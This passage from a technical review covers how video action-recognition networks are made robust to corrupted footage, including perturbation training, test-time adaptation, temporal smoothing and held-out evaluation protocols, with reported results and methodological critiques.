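H is the entropy of the prediction divided by the number of classes. It is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes and low when the classifier is nearly certain of one. Subtracting H discourages overconfidence on altered videos, which are supposed to be confusing. Kim and colleagues also start with clean videos and make the changes harder as training goes on, because very hard examples early in training can do more harm than good.

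The classifiers were tested on real footage from a different source than their training videos. One set learned 28 actions from 3,445 HMDB51 videos, mostly film clips, and was tested on the same actions in 43,406 Kinetics videos from YouTube. Another set learned 65 actions from UCF101. Training with the new method gave better results than training with random changes or no changes for all three architectures tested: a convolutional network (TSM) and two transformer-based ones (Video Swin and Uniformer).

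This is a strong design because the test contains no synthetic perturbations, so the classifier can't have trained on the test perturbations. Kim and colleagues similarly note that testing on artificially altered videos rules out using the same alterations in training.

For datasets with different classes, they compare features instead. They average the features of the labelled videos in each new class, then give a test video the class whose average is most similar. This needs some labels from the new dataset but no retraining. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would favour the least similar class, presumably a misprint.)

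### Adapting while the classifier runs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a finished classifier during use, without labels. Lin, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition*, introduced ViTTA, which they present as the first such method for action recognition. It works as follows:

1. Before use, software records the mean and variance of the features that clean training videos produce in the later layers of the network.
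2. When a new video arrives, the software samples its frames twice, calculates the same statistics and adds them to a running average. The new video has a weight of 0.1 and the old average a weight of 0.9.
3. The software changes the network's weights slightly to bring the running average closer to the recorded values. It also penalises disagreement between the predictions for the two samples.
4. The adjusted network labels the video.

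Lin and colleagues tested ViTTA with a convolutional network and a transformer on UCF101, SSv2 and Kinetics-400, under 12 corruptions. They report that ViTTA improved both networks substantially, while adaptation methods designed for images helped only marginally. All the corruptions were at severity level 5, so these results don't show how much the method helps under milder ones.

If each new video has a weight of 0.1, 90% of the running average reflects new conditions after 22 videos. For a system that classifies one clip per second, that is 22 seconds after fog rolls in. Lin and colleagues found that the network quickly recovered its original accuracy once the corruption stopped.

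ViTTA assumes that a change in feature statistics comes from a fault. But a street camera may record only passing cars for hours, and those clips would have different statistics from a varied training set even in perfect weather. The method could then distort features that were working well. A tester should therefore run it on long, ordinary recordings from the camera as well as on shuffled test videos from many classes.

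Zhang and colleagues found that when videos are matched with written descriptions, perturbations cause a few items to dominate the search results, regardless of the query. Their method keeps a record of recent matches and lowers the scores of items that match too often. Classifiers can fail in a similar way. Under strong noise, SlowFast labelled many unrelated SSv2 videos "Showing something next to something". But the same correction would be risky for a fight alarm, because "no fight" should be its most common answer.

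### Smoothing features over time

Dutson and colleagues keep their frame-by-frame networks unchanged and insert small adapters that smooth the features over time:

smoothed feature = β × new feature + (1 − β) × previous smoothed feature

With β = 0.2, a damaged frame contributes only a fifth of the result, but a real change in the scene also takes several frames to register fully. In the more advanced versions, a small controller network therefore sets β separately for each feature, based on the current and previous frames. The best version can also use features from neighbouring positions to follow a moving object.

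When random patches were missing from noisy video, the adapters raised the quality (PSNR) of a denoising network's output from 18.9 to 35.5 decibels and cut frame-to-frame variation by 87%. When whole frames were missing, the variation also fell, but quality dropped from 33.4 to 27.3 decibels. Dutson and colleagues call this the only notable exception to the improvements, but the average error of a depth-estimation network also rose by 10% to 19% under three of the five corruptions.

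Retraining the denoising network improved quality more than adding adapters did. In simulated rain, adapters alone raised PSNR from 21.4 to 28.6 decibels, retraining alone raised it to 32.2, and doing both raised it to 32.6. Adding adapters to the retrained network mainly made its output steadier, with 18% less variation between frames.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to video classifiers, which already combine information from many frames. Dutson and colleagues also trained and tested each set of adapters on the same kind of corruption, so their results don't show whether the adapters help against other kinds. They had some difficulty getting depth adapters trained on simulated video to work on real video.

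### Predicting the next action from damaged video

Mohammadi and Rowlands (2026), in *Reliable Egocentric Action Anticipation via Temporal Reliability Suppression and Compositional Graph Decoding*, studied a harder task. Their network takes ten seconds of kitchen video filmed from the cook's viewpoint and predicts the next action half a second before it starts. It must get both the verb and the noun right, such as "cut" and "knife".

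The network receives ten sets of features, one for each sampled frame. Mohammadi and Rowlands perturbed these features rather than the video itself. Masking six of the ten sets by replacing them with zeros cut the accuracy of the network trained on clean data from 33.6% to 9.4%.

The method combined three remedies. The first was training on damaged features, with noise, zeros or smoothing applied to three of the ten feature sets in about 60% of the training clips. The second was a small module that estimates how unreliable each frame is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduces the network's attention to that frame accordingly. The third was a graph of how often each verb and noun occur together in the training labels, used to lower the scores of unlikely pairs such as "open knife".

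The table shows their average results for two groups of perturbations. The familiar group consists of masking, noise, and a combination of noise, smoothing and masking. The unfamiliar group consists of replacing frames with earlier ones, swapping frames, and freezing the sequence, none of which occurred in training.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
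| Clean-trained | 33.6 | 13.2 | 27.8 | 20.5 |
| Trained on damage | 28.4 | 20.8 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Trained on damage, with reliability module | 29.5 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| Trained on damage, with graph | 31.3 | 25.3 | 27.4 | 26.3 |
| All three remedies | 33.0 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 29.1 |

Training on perturbed input raised overall average accuracy by 2.1 points. The whole gain came from the kinds of perturbation used in training, since accuracy fell by 3.5 points under unfamiliar perturbations and by 5.2 points on clean input.

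The network with all three remedies beat the clean-trained network in both groups of perturbations and nearly matched it on clean input. Its lead under unfamiliar perturbations probably comes from the graph. Mohammadi and Rowlands compared a network with and without the graph in three cases, and each time the graph raised accuracy, by 2.9 to 3.8 points on clean input and by 3.1 to 4.3 points under unfamiliar perturbations. They didn't add the graph to the clean-trained network, but a similar gain would bring that network to about 31% under unfamiliar perturbations, above the 29.7% of the network with all three remedies.

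Under the combined damage, the reliability module raised the accuracy of the network trained on damage from 20.7% to 24.0%, but suppressing frames at random gave 23.8%. Identifying the damaged frames therefore added little in that test. The module can't detect a freeze, because it examines each frame separately and a repeated frame looks normal by itself.

### Holding out whole types of perturbation

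After training for robustness, a fair retest has to hold out whole types of perturbation, not only severity levels. If a network was trained on noise at levels 1 to 3, testing it on noise at level 5 shows whether it can handle stronger noise, but not how it will handle fog. Mohammadi and Rowlands follow this principle in their separate blur test. Because the network had trained on a milder form of smoothing, they describe the test as a change of severity and leave it out of the main average.

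Closely related types of perturbation have to be held out of training together. In the experiment by Yi and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under shot noise by 14 points, so shot noise was hardly new to that network even though its formula is different.

The network that Yi and colleagues trained on bit errors was one of only two in the 40-class experiment with a higher mPC than the clean-trained network. Bit errors and packet loss both damage the encoded video, and the damage spreads to later frames in the same way, so a fair test of this network has to exclude both.

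| | Clean-trained | Trained on bit errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.9% | 77.8% | −1.1 |
| Average of all 12 corruptions | 65.8% | 66.5% | +0.7 |
| Without bit errors | 65.6% | 65.8% | +0.2 |
| Without bit errors or packet loss | 65.0% | 64.9% | −0.1 |

The gain shrinks when the average excludes bit errors and disappears when it also excludes packet loss. The original gain of 0.7 points could also have been due to chance, since the 40 classes have only about 2,000 test videos.

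The example also shows why clean accuracy should be reported with every gain. On the ten remaining corruptions, the network trained on bit errors retained 83.4% of its clean accuracy, and the network trained on clean video retained 82.4%. The retained share alone would show an improvement of one percentage point, although the network trained on bit errors was slightly less accurate both on clean video and under these ten corruptions.

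To apply the rule to a new training method, the tester can sort the perturbations into families, such as noise, blur, weather, compression and transmission, timing, and camera motion. With these six families, the tester trains six networks, each on five families, and tests each network on the family left out of its training. A seventh network, trained on clean video for the same number of steps, is the baseline. If the method adds a component, such as the verb–noun graph, the baseline should have it too.

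Test-time adaptation needs a slightly different procedure because the classifier adapts to the test videos. The tester can choose the learning rate and other settings using some families of perturbations, then measure accuracy on the rest. Restoring the original weights before each perturbation prevents adaptation to one from affecting the score on the next. A separate run without resets shows how accuracy changes when one perturbation follows another, as when the weather changes during the day.

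The deployed network can train on all six families, since the operator wants it to handle every fault on the list. Its own sweep will then contain only perturbations from families it trained on, so the average from the six held-out tests is a better estimate of its accuracy under a fault that is not on the list. Footage from the camera can show whether that estimate is realistic.
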